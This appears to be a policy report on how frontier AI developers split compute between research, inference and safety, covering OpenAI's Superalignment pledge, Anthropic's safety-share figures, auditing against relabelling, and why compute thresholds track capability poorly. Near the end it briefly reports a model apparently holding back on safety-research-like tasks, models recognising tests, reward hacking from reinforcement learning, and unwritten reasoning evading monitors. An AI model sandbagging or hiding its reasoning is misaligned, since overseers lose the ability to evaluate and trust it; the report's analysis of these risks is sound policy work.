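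Claude was in effect rating itself, so a separate measure would be a useful check. Internal inference is a good candidate because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of who led a task.

The compute spent on internal inference can also understate automation. An agent may use a few dollars of inference to start an experiment that costs thousands, and the records would list those thousands under experiments. The Institute for Progress proposes that companies report compute for AI-designed and human-designed experiments separately. Dean and Larsen propose that each record of internal inference link to any research jobs that the inference launched.

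Even a complete record of compute use might give little warning of a sharp acceleration in AI progress. Chan and colleagues note that a developer could automate almost every research task and still depend on people for one, such as choosing the overall direction. Automating that last task might speed up progress enormously while barely changing the compute figures.

They rate the measure as moderately to highly feasible. The main work is building a system that sorts jobs into categories, and an AI classifier could do much of the sorting. But they rate it as highly sensitive, because rivals could learn how much compute a company has and how efficiently it does research. Many frontier developers stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024. The Institute for Progress thinks public interest outweighs commercial secrecy here and asks companies to publish their compute use by task,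 though it opposes a legal requirement.

### Compute's share of research spending

Another of Chan and colleagues' measures needs only a company's budget. They call it the capital share of AI research and development (R&D) spending:

capital share = (compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending) × 100

Total R&D spending includes labour, compute and all other research costs. A developer that spends $6 billion on research compute, $2 billion on research staff and $0.5 billion on other research costs has a capital share of 6 ÷ 8.5, or 71%. If it spends $9 billion on compute the next year and the same on everything else, its capital share rises to 78%.

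The increase in capital share may mean that AI systems are doing work the company would otherwise have hired people to do. It may equally mean that the company ran a larger training run or that chip rental prices rose by half. Anthropic's purchases of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 would have raised its capital share even if no researcher had changed how they worked. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measure alongside the distribution of compute, to see whether the extra money went to inference or training.

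The measure's main advantage is convenience. Chan and colleagues rate it as highly feasible because companies already separate compute from salaries for budgeting and tax, and tax law already defines R&D. It is only moderately sensitive because one percentage discloses little about a company's methods. It also provides no information about safety unless the company calculates it separately for its safety teams.

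### Researchers by team

Counting people is the most direct way to see whether a company is building up its safety teams. Chan and colleagues would count AI researchers by team and seniority, excluding marketing, legal and business staff and people who build products on top of existing models. They would also use evidence such as salaries or compute budgets to track how much researchers' performance varies, because a widening gap might mean that some researchers benefit far more from AI tools than others.

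A falling headcount could be a sign of automation, and it would also leave fewer people to check what the AI systems produce. A steady headcount does not rule out automation, because people may become more valuable just before full automation, when they do the remaining tasks that AI cannot, and a company might keep hiring until then. Headcount also changes with funding and the labour market.

Staff counts are easy to collect, because personnel departments keep them and outsiders can estimate them from sites such as LinkedIn. Performance data are harder to standardise, and publishing salaries would cause trouble inside any company. Chan and colleagues rate both feasibility and sensitivity as moderate to high.

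### OpenAI's split between research and inference

Epoch AI has estimated OpenAI's split for 2024 from financial documents that the company shared with investors that September, which journalists then reported. The documents gave $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years, so that OpenAI had really bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Since nobody outside knows how OpenAI distinguishes training from research, Epoch AI added them together:

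| OpenAI's compute in 2024 | $ billion | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training and research | 5.0 | 74 |
| Inference | 1.8 | 26 |

The guess about the accounting has a fairly small effect on the result. Research and training make up 69% of the total if the $1 billion is taken at face value, and 77% if the cost is spread over three years. The documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024, but OpenAI's revenue and reported losses are consistent with the totals.

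Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total cloud compute spending for 2025 at $16.3 billion. Its analysis of GPT-5 used an earlier projection of about $9 billion for research compute. On these figures, research accounts for about 55% of the spending and inference about 45%, which is consistent with Epoch AI's later judgement that the two were roughly equal.

OpenAI's research share therefore fell by nearly 20 percentage points in a year, while its spending on research compute rose by about 80%. OpenAI was also serving many more customers, so the drop in share doesn't mean it was turning away from frontier research.

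Neither year's figure appears to include the compute that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Counting it could lower the 2025 research share from 55% to as little as 44%.

Most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, according to Epoch AI. Gan calculates from one frontier developer's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That share includes internal use of models as well as research.

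### Experiments and final training runs

Denain and Wu's finding that final training runs took only 10% to 23% of research compute spending starts from each company's research budget. OpenAI's is the $5 billion above, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed theirs in their share-offering documents. For the cost of final runs, the researchers mostly started from published estimates of each model's training compute and used this formula:

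cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the developer achieves. At 25% utilisation, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP on chips with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second needs about 11.2 million chip-hours, which cost about $22 million at $2 each. The cost is about $37 million at 15% utilisation and about $16 million at 35%. Denain and Wu drew utilisation and price at random from plausible ranges 50,000 times to see how much the result could vary.

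For GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about how much computation the run used. It assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At the top of all three ranges, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of OpenAI's $5 billion. The finding that most of the money went elsewhere is therefore much more certain than the estimate of 10%.

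The Chinese figures rest on less evidence. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounted for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated spending on final runs, and it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share MiniMax spent on final runs drops from 23% to about 12%. The 12% figure is too low, because the total still includes the research behind those models.

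Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, since they can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs is consistent with this, but Z.ai's share is not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. A report that covered only final runs would leave out about 90% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, including most of whatever it spent on safety experiments.

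### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-known figure for safety's share of compute, now out of date, comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023). OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years."

OpenAI's 20% promise applied only to compute it had secured by mid-2023, not what it acquired later, so the promise was smaller than it sounded. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. If it had secured roughly that much by July, a fifth would be about 21,000, or 1.2% of the capacity it had two years later. "Secured" might also have covered chips OpenAI had contracted for but not yet received, which would make the promise larger.

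The timing was also unclear. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), one person familiar with the team said OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute at the end.

About six people who knew the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team, by then about 25 people, and moved its members to other work. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware.

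These accounts are mostly anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, said in Senate testimony that the team's leaders resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. A plan to spend most of the compute in the fourth year could in principle explain a low share in the first. It cannot explain a low share after OpenAI closed the team, unless other teams took over the work.

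OpenAI says that other teams were always part of the plan. In its original announcement, it introduced the compute and the new team together, but said it expected many teams to contribute. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), senators' first question to the company was about the commitment. OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise to give 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then described the commitment as "at least 20%" for "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post that NDTV reproduced.

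Altman's wording changes both what counts toward the pledge and the total it is measured against. Safety efforts are a much broader category than the control of superintelligent AI, so more compute use counts. But 20% of all OpenAI's compute would have been about 350,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 17 times the amount in the narrow reading of the original pledge. A company could say it had kept either version, and outsiders would need different records to check each one.

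### What developers reported in 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, covers how the company allocates its compute. According to Soni, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research during a sample week in July went to safety work. The share was 12% for research that AI systems carried out themselves. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted as capability work any work that advanced safety and capability equally.

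The 6% is a share of research compute, so safety's share of all Anthropic's compute must be lower if none of the compute that serves customers counts as safety. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the same figures as 6% to 12% of the company's "computing resources" going to "safety monitoring". Someone who read only that article could easily think the figures are shares of the whole company's compute, and that this compute goes to monitoring models rather than studying them.

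The sample also covers only one week, which ran from 13 to 20 July according to IT之家. If a large training run had started on the 14th, safety's share would have dropped without any change in the safety teams' work. Publishing figures for every week of a year would prevent a company from choosing a week when safety's share was unusually high.

The 12% for AI-led research does not necessarily mean that Anthropic has automated safety research faster than other research. Large training runs use much of the compute in human-led capability work. If the AI-led total leaves them out, safety's share would be higher even if people and AI systems divided their time between safety and other research the same way. Anthropic also warns that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so a share of compute does not measure its whole safety effort.

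OpenAI's most relevant figure for 2026 covers safety monitoring rather than safety research. In August, the company said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If a job costs $100 without monitoring and $120 with it, monitoring is about 17% of the total. A developer that monitored all its work this way and counted the cost as safety spending could almost meet a 20% target without employing any safety researchers. Monitoring is valuable because it may stop an AI agent from doing damage, but it applies what researchers already know, so a target intended to produce new knowledge would have to exclude it.

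### People, papers and outside money

Safety's share of a developer's research staff can differ from its share of compute because safety researchers may need fewer chips than the people who train large models. For example, a developer could employ 15% of its researchers on safety while giving them 6% of its research compute. The public headcounts are old and partial. The Superalignment team had 25 people in May 2024, but it was only one part of OpenAI's safety staff. By that August, Fortune (2024) had named eight further departures, including the co-founder John Schulman. Lists like this usually omit new hires, so they can make a team look smaller than it is.

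The data on published papers are even older. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. That period predates most of the present industry, and the share of papers is a poor measure of the share of effort. Frontier developers now publish much less about how they build their models. If they keep publishing safety research while withholding capabilities research, safety's share of papers will rise even if its share of the work does not.

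Safety funding from outside the companies is easier to identify than their own safety spending, but it is much smaller than their research compute budgets. The UK's alignment fund is £15 million (about $20 million), while OpenAI was expected to spend roughly $9 billion on research compute in 2025. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, which would cover evaluating models and advising government as well as any support for safety teams.

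Anthropic's internal safety compute is probably worth far more than the British fund. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. If about 73% of that went to research and 6% of the research share went to safety, safety work used about $390 million of compute. This is a rough upper estimate, because the 73% includes some compute for other internal uses and the 6% comes from one week. Even a quarter of that amount would be nearly five times the whole fund. Companies therefore hold the best evidence about safety spending, and the figures outsiders can collect cover a small part of that spending.

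### Proposals for a minimum share

Some researchers want rules that reserve a share of developers' resources for safety. A group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued in 2024 that developers should spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. Gan describes a newer proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which would set minimum compute shares for customers and for transparent safety research, limit the models companies may use for research, and cap the risk they may take each month.

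A third is far above current practice. The invented developer would have to raise safety from 6 to nearly 22 of its 65 points of research compute. Anthropic's 6% is even further from a third, though the comparison isn't exact, because a budget includes salaries and "ethical use" covers more than safety research.

A developer could give safety research more compute by taking it from customers or from capabilities research, and Gan compares the two options in an economic model. The developer in the model starts by giving 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Doubling safety's share by taking 5 points from customers would cut their compute by a ninth. Taking the 5 points from capabilities research would slow progress by about 5%, because Gan assumes that the pace of research is proportional to the square root of its compute, and the square root of 45/50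 is about 0.95.

Whether compute for safety research should come from customers or from capabilities research depends largely on what happens once the developer has finished pushing the frontier. If customers can then use all the compute that research no longer needs, they lose a lot with every month of delay, so it is better to take compute from them now. If they can't use it, they lose less from delay, and capabilities research should give up compute too. It is also better to take compute from research when research already has a large enough share, and Gan finds that this is true of the developer that puts 73% of its spending into uses other than serving paying customers.

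In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe without extra safety work is 75%. Spending compute on safety early cuts it to 51%, but customers give up about 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period of rapid progress. These figures depend on assumptions about risk and are not forecasts. The more useful finding for policy is that a fixed share of compute for safety, chosen before anybody knows how well safety research works, does nearly as well as a better-informed choice, unless safety work also advances capability, which is a common complaint about safety research.

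If safety researchers need fewer chips than other researchers, a high minimum share of compute for safety could push a company to run large, wasteful experiments to meet the requirement while it remains short of people with good ideas. A minimum for safety staff or total safety spending would avoid some of this, but a company could meet it just as easily with weak projects.

### Relabelling

A company that falls short of a minimum can move resources into safety or, more easily, change what it counts as safety. The hypothetical developer could raise its safety share from 7% to 10% without changing how it uses its chips, by reclassifying 3 of its 14 percentage points of post-training as safety. It could reasonably justify this on the grounds that training from human feedback teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests.

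Research tax incentives show that companies relabel spending when enough money depends on the label. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), Zhao Chen and colleagues studied a Chinese policy that cut the tax rate of firms whose R&D spending passed a set percentage of sales. Reported R&D rose, partly because firms relabelled other expenses as research. The economists estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported R&D.

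If a frontier developer inflated its safety share to the same extent, a reported 20% would really be about 15%. Most of the R&D that Chinese firms reported was real, so a minimum safety share might still increase safety work. But administrative expenses are fairly easy to tell from research, whereas safety and capabilities research can use the same code, chips and staff, so AI developers might relabel a larger share of their spending.

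Supporters of such rules reply that fixed definitions and audits can limit the damage. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic treats mixed work similarly but less strictly, since its rule is known to cover only work that advances both equally. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, the invented developer could not reclassify its human-feedback training, because that training also makes the model more useful. But their definition gives no credit for much valuable safety research, and it might steer companies towards projects whose main merit is that they don't improve capabilities.

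Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks describing perhaps 30 projects that the company has classed as non-capabilities work. Auditors would check the report. Projects would be chosen at random, weighted by compute, so one that used twice as much compute would be twice as likely to appear. If a company had mislabelled 10% of the compute in that class, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If it had mislabelled only 2%, the chance would be about 45%. Both figures assume that auditors would recognise a mislabelled project, which is the main difficulty.

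They would also have companies report in a form that carries legal liability, such as a financial disclosure, partly because executives who could be punished for a false figure would have a reason to check it. Dean and Larsen concede that a company could still move capabilities work to computers outside the reporting system, and that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, it is larger than the 4% that goes to non-capabilities research in their illustrative report. Auditing that accurate could confirm a large shift, such as their example of a developer that cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%, but it could not reliably distinguish a company that uses 4% of its compute for safety research from one that uses 8%.

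## Why compute and spending are imperfect signs of dangerous capability

Even a perfectly audited record of compute would measure only what a developer puts into its models, while governments worry mostly about what the models can do. In the early 2020s, compute and capability rose together closely enough for regulators to base rules on the relationship. That relationship has since weakened, and a model can now be much more capable than regulators would expect from its training compute.

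### From compute to capability

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Researchers score its predictions with a number called the loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. They found that loss falls smoothly as a developer uses more compute and data, and they call this pattern a scaling law. In simplified form:

loss = floor + *A* ÷ *C*ᵅ

Here *C* is the training compute, *A* and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments, and the floor is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor. If α were 0.05, ten times as much compute would remove about 11% of the loss above the floor, and another tenfold increase would remove about 11% of what was left. Progress from compute alone therefore requires very large increases in compute, and a developer that loses compute loses less progress than one might expect. ChinaTalk's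 *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses this to argue that American companies could give up a large share of their compute and probably still stay ahead of Chinese ones.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why the scaling pattern suited regulators. They could track who was buying chips and power, predict roughly how good a model would be before anyone trained it, and put the regulatory burden on a few rich companies. But scaling laws predict loss, which is only a rough guide to particular abilities. Nobody could have used a scaling law to predict when models would start to find flaws in software.

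In January 2025, Caputo also thought that pre-training might be nearing its limits because developers were running short of good text. That now looks premature, since the loss of OpenAI's models fell steeply in 2026. Compute thresholds became less reliable anyway, mainly because developers found other ways to improve their models.

### Better algorithms

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year.

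Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a limit on compute might also slow algorithmic progress. To find out how much, Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two openly documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett found the paper that introduced it, added up the compute used to train every model in the experiments, and recorded the speed of the hardware.

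Some innovations needed very little compute. The experiments behind the transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 running at 30% of its peak speed could do in about a day and a half. Others needed many chips but almost no total calculation. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, but only for short tests. A quarter of the innovations used a negligible number of FLOP.

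Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s per research group, about what one server holds. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to stop rival countries from making such progress.

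Barnett may have underestimated the compute needed, because the study counted only published experiments, and a successful paper may come after many failures. Denain and Wu found that final training runs take a minority of research compute, which suggests that there is a lot of this unpublished work. Developers also have to check that an idea still works at scale, which can take far more compute than the first test. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably have used them more carefully, so they may have needed less compute than the published amounts. Barnett's study also leaves out post-training and the private methods of companies such as OpenAI, and it counts a minor improvement the same as the transformer.

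Compute may also matter more in the future. Among innovations that used a measurable amount of compute, the FLOP used in experiments grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that continued to 2028, the median innovation would need about 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow progress, although it would still be 10 to 100 times lower than the compute developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

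### How a fixed threshold ages

Suppose a dangerous capability costs 10²⁶ FLOP today and a government sets its reporting threshold there. The compute needed for the same capability then falls as algorithms improve. The estimate of a threefold gain each year dates from 2024, and recent gains may be tenfold or more:

| Years after the rule | FLOP needed if efficiency triples each year | FLOP needed if it rises tenfold each year |
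|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |

Under Sastry and colleagues' assumptions, the first run takes about 39,000 H100s for 100 days. Two years later, the same run would take about 4,300 if the number of chips needed fell threefold each year, or about 390 if it fell tenfold.

A dollar threshold goes out of date even faster, because chips also do more work per dollar each year. Barnett estimates this gain at about 1.3 times a year. Combined with the slower rate of algorithmic progress, that would make a given capability about 3.9 times cheaper each year. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $225 million. Two years later, the same capability would cost about $15 million.

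Anthropic has now provided evidence that this is happening. On 4 December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some much less, even though some of them had advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese report, adds that McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to algorithms and expected it to speed up as AI systems do more of the research. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes post-training and worries about its effect on proposed treaties. Some of these treaties assume that governments can monitor every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model, which gets harder as smaller clusters become sufficient. A commenter on the post pointed out that the largest models may still have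 used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, since McCandlish said only "most".

A compute threshold for a single training run also becomes small compared with the compute a developer owns or rents. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second per H100-equivalent and 35% utilisation, OpenAI's 1.743 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about 1.9 days, and half of them could do it nearly 100 times in a year. No developer could train a model this way, because the chips are in many places and are busy with other work, but the arithmetic shows that a count of OpenAI's chips is very weak evidence of which of its models crossed the threshold.

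### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The scaling laws that impressed regulators describe pre-training. The pre-training loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

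Progress did not slow down in that period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The faster growth began around April 2024, about when developers began to concentrate on reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that reinforcement learning was the cause, but it fits one supplier's account. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), an executive at Scale AI, which sells training data and has an interest in the trend, says that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

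Reinforcement learning also uses compute, and the same executive expects it to use a great deal. A threshold can cover that compute only if the rule counts the model's practice attempts, which Dean and Larsen would record as inference. For example, a model that used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in pre-training and 5 × 10²⁵ on practice attempts would exceed a threshold of 10²⁶ only if the attempts counted as training.

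Training compute doesn't include the compute a model uses after training. A reasoning model gives better answers when its user pays for longer chains of thought, and an agent can work on a task for hours. GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, needed a median of about 15 hours to break into the UK's simulated company network. Someone who stopped every attempt after an hour would probably have judged the model harmless. Two customers can therefore get quite different capabilities from the same model, depending on how much they spend.

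### Distillation from stronger models

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company that does this avoids much of the expense of finding out what good answers look like, so its model can do more than one would expect from the company's own compute and spending.

The sums involved can be small. Dwarkesh Podcast's *What I learned this week* guesses that a trillion tokens might be enough to capture most of what is valuable in a frontier model. That many output tokens would cost $25 million at the $25 per million that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6. The post acknowledges that the trillion is a guess, and it could be far off. The buyer's accounts would show the purchase as software services, which no register of chips or training runs would include.

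Developers try to prevent distillation by hiding their models' chains of thought. According to the post, this probably doesn't work, because a customer can tell the model to write out its reasoning in the answer, and because an agent's most instructive actions, such as editing files, often happen on the customer's computer.

Distillation is only one way Chinese companies can follow American ones. They can also copy efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, buy similar training data more cheaply, read blog posts, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after the cyclists who save energy by riding close behind someone else. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the US. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* cites an Epoch AI finding that models with downloadable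 weights are about four months behind the best closed ones. The estimates differ partly because they compare different groups of models.

A frontier developer's spending also lowers the cost of similar capabilities for everyone behind it. A tracker that assigned risk to each company by its own compute would therefore overstate the risk from the followers' chips and understate the risk from the leader's research.

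### Small specialised models

A model that works only with DNA or protein sequences has far less to learn than a general-purpose model, so it can be dangerous in its own field with little compute. The US Treasury's lower investment threshold for biological models, 10²⁴ FLOP, allows for this. But even a run of that size needs only about 390 H100s for 100 days, which many companies and universities could rent.

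Ren and colleagues found that chat models trained with more compute knew more about weapons, but they tested only general models, so the finding does not carry over to specialised ones. It is also of little use for judging a general model that someone has downloaded and trained further on dangerous material, which may take a tiny fraction of the original compute. For both specialised and retrained models, the training data is a better warning sign than the number of chips.

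### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this. They argue that a large training run is a good reason to ask questions, and that a regulator needs some way to decide whom to ask first. Before a run starts, the developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, but nobody can test the model yet.

This argument still holds despite distillation, because someone has to build the stronger model first. As long as followers are several months behind, the largest developers' training runs give regulators some warning of what smaller developers will soon be able to do.

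A compute threshold flags some harmless models, which requires some unnecessary reporting, and misses dangerous models below it. Better algorithms make these misses more common. Lowering the threshold reduces them but covers more small companies, since a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs only about $22 million. McCandlish proposes applying the lower threshold only to large developers. According to IT之家, Anthropic has recommended this since June 2026, although it expects the change to bring more of its own models under regulation than most competitors'. McCandlish also wants rules to depend on what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

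Company-wide thresholds avoid some of the problem of thresholds becoming outdated. OpenAI's total capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, so a company-wide threshold that covered it in 2023 would still cover it by a wide margin. Such a threshold would identify the developers to question even if they trained every model just below 10²⁶ FLOP. It would miss a small laboratory with a dangerous biological model, and Caputo expects the number of capable developers to grow as they rely less on enormous pre-training runs.

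### Measuring capability directly

An alternative to tracking compute and spending is to test what models can do. Such evaluations measure what regulators care about, but they become less informative as scores approach the maximum. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, when the test appeared in 2020. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score much above 93% is impossible. The last few points of improvement were therefore almost useless for judging how much better the newer models were, and companies stopped reporting the results.

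Harder tests have the same life cycle, and it is getting shorter. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a group that evaluates models, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to automated AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Their evidence comes from public models.

Evaluations of public models come late, because a company may use a model internally for months before release. A model that speeds up AI research may have its most important effects during that time. Anthropic has disclosed results for three internal models, dated August, September and November 2026, that it had not released by early December. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes the November model as a marked improvement on Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model at the time.

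A low score can also mean that the testers gave the model too little time or poor tools, or that the model held back, as GPT-6 Astra apparently did on tasks that looked like safety research. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The warning concerns tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but the same problem applies to capability tests whenever a model has a reason to appear weaker. Even so, OpenAI found that models that scored better on one alignment test also tended to behave better in real use, so the test remained useful for ranking models.

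### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

OpenAI has responded to these problems by measuring pre-training itself. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in November 2026, published the company's figures for its models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on them.

Perplexity is another way to express the loss. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens in a text the model has not seen, where *p* is the probability the model gave each token before seeing it. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. If a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its loss would be (0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 2 = 1.04 and its perplexity about 2.8. That is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

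OpenAI measures this on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of training. Assuming that it uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, the figures translate like this:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
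| 0.68–0.70 (expected) | 1.97–2.01 | Further abilities that nobody can yet name |

Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute for a tracker because it falls whether a developer uses more chips or better algorithms. It also doesn't saturate the way school-style tests do. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it gives earlier warning than most evaluations.

Eight days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, made perplexity part of a broader plan. They want evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and they want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a developer would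 have to show that people could still monitor its models. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's proposal did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman's later statement settled only what the milestone would be about.

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of perplexity. Developers measure it on different test data, it does not correspond to any task people care about, it ignores progress after pre-training, and nobody knows the lowest value a model can reach. As a model approaches that value, a tiny fall in perplexity may bring a large gain in ability, so a limit set in equal steps of perplexity would allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

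Comparing models' losses is difficult even on the same text, because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 225. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200 longer ones, their average losses per token are 0.90 and about 1.13. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead removes this distortion. According to Mowshowitz, critics have asked whether OpenAI corrected its own curve for a change in how text was divided into tokens, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

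### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve, praised OpenAI for sharing its data, and argued that a limit on loss would need other measures beside it. The central evidence compares loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

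| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

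The GPT-4.5 comparison is weaker evidence than it first seems, because OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length and did not do the same with GPT-4.5. The table therefore compares a finished reasoning model with one that had unused potential. Pachocki argues that perplexity measures this potential. But that is little help to a regulator who wants to know how dangerous a model is today, and the rise from 127 to 149 at nearly constant loss remains a serious problem for any limit based on loss alone.

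Kaplan also expects a limit on pre-training to give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning. If the rewards are badly designed, reinforcement learning can teach a model to chase high scores or pursue goals its developer never intended. Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, on which lower is better, were 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 and 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. This suggests that a well pre-trained model may be easier to align than a weaker one given heavy reinforcement learning afterwards. Kaplan cautions that larger models are also better at recognising tests, which could lower their scores without making them safer. They can also do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

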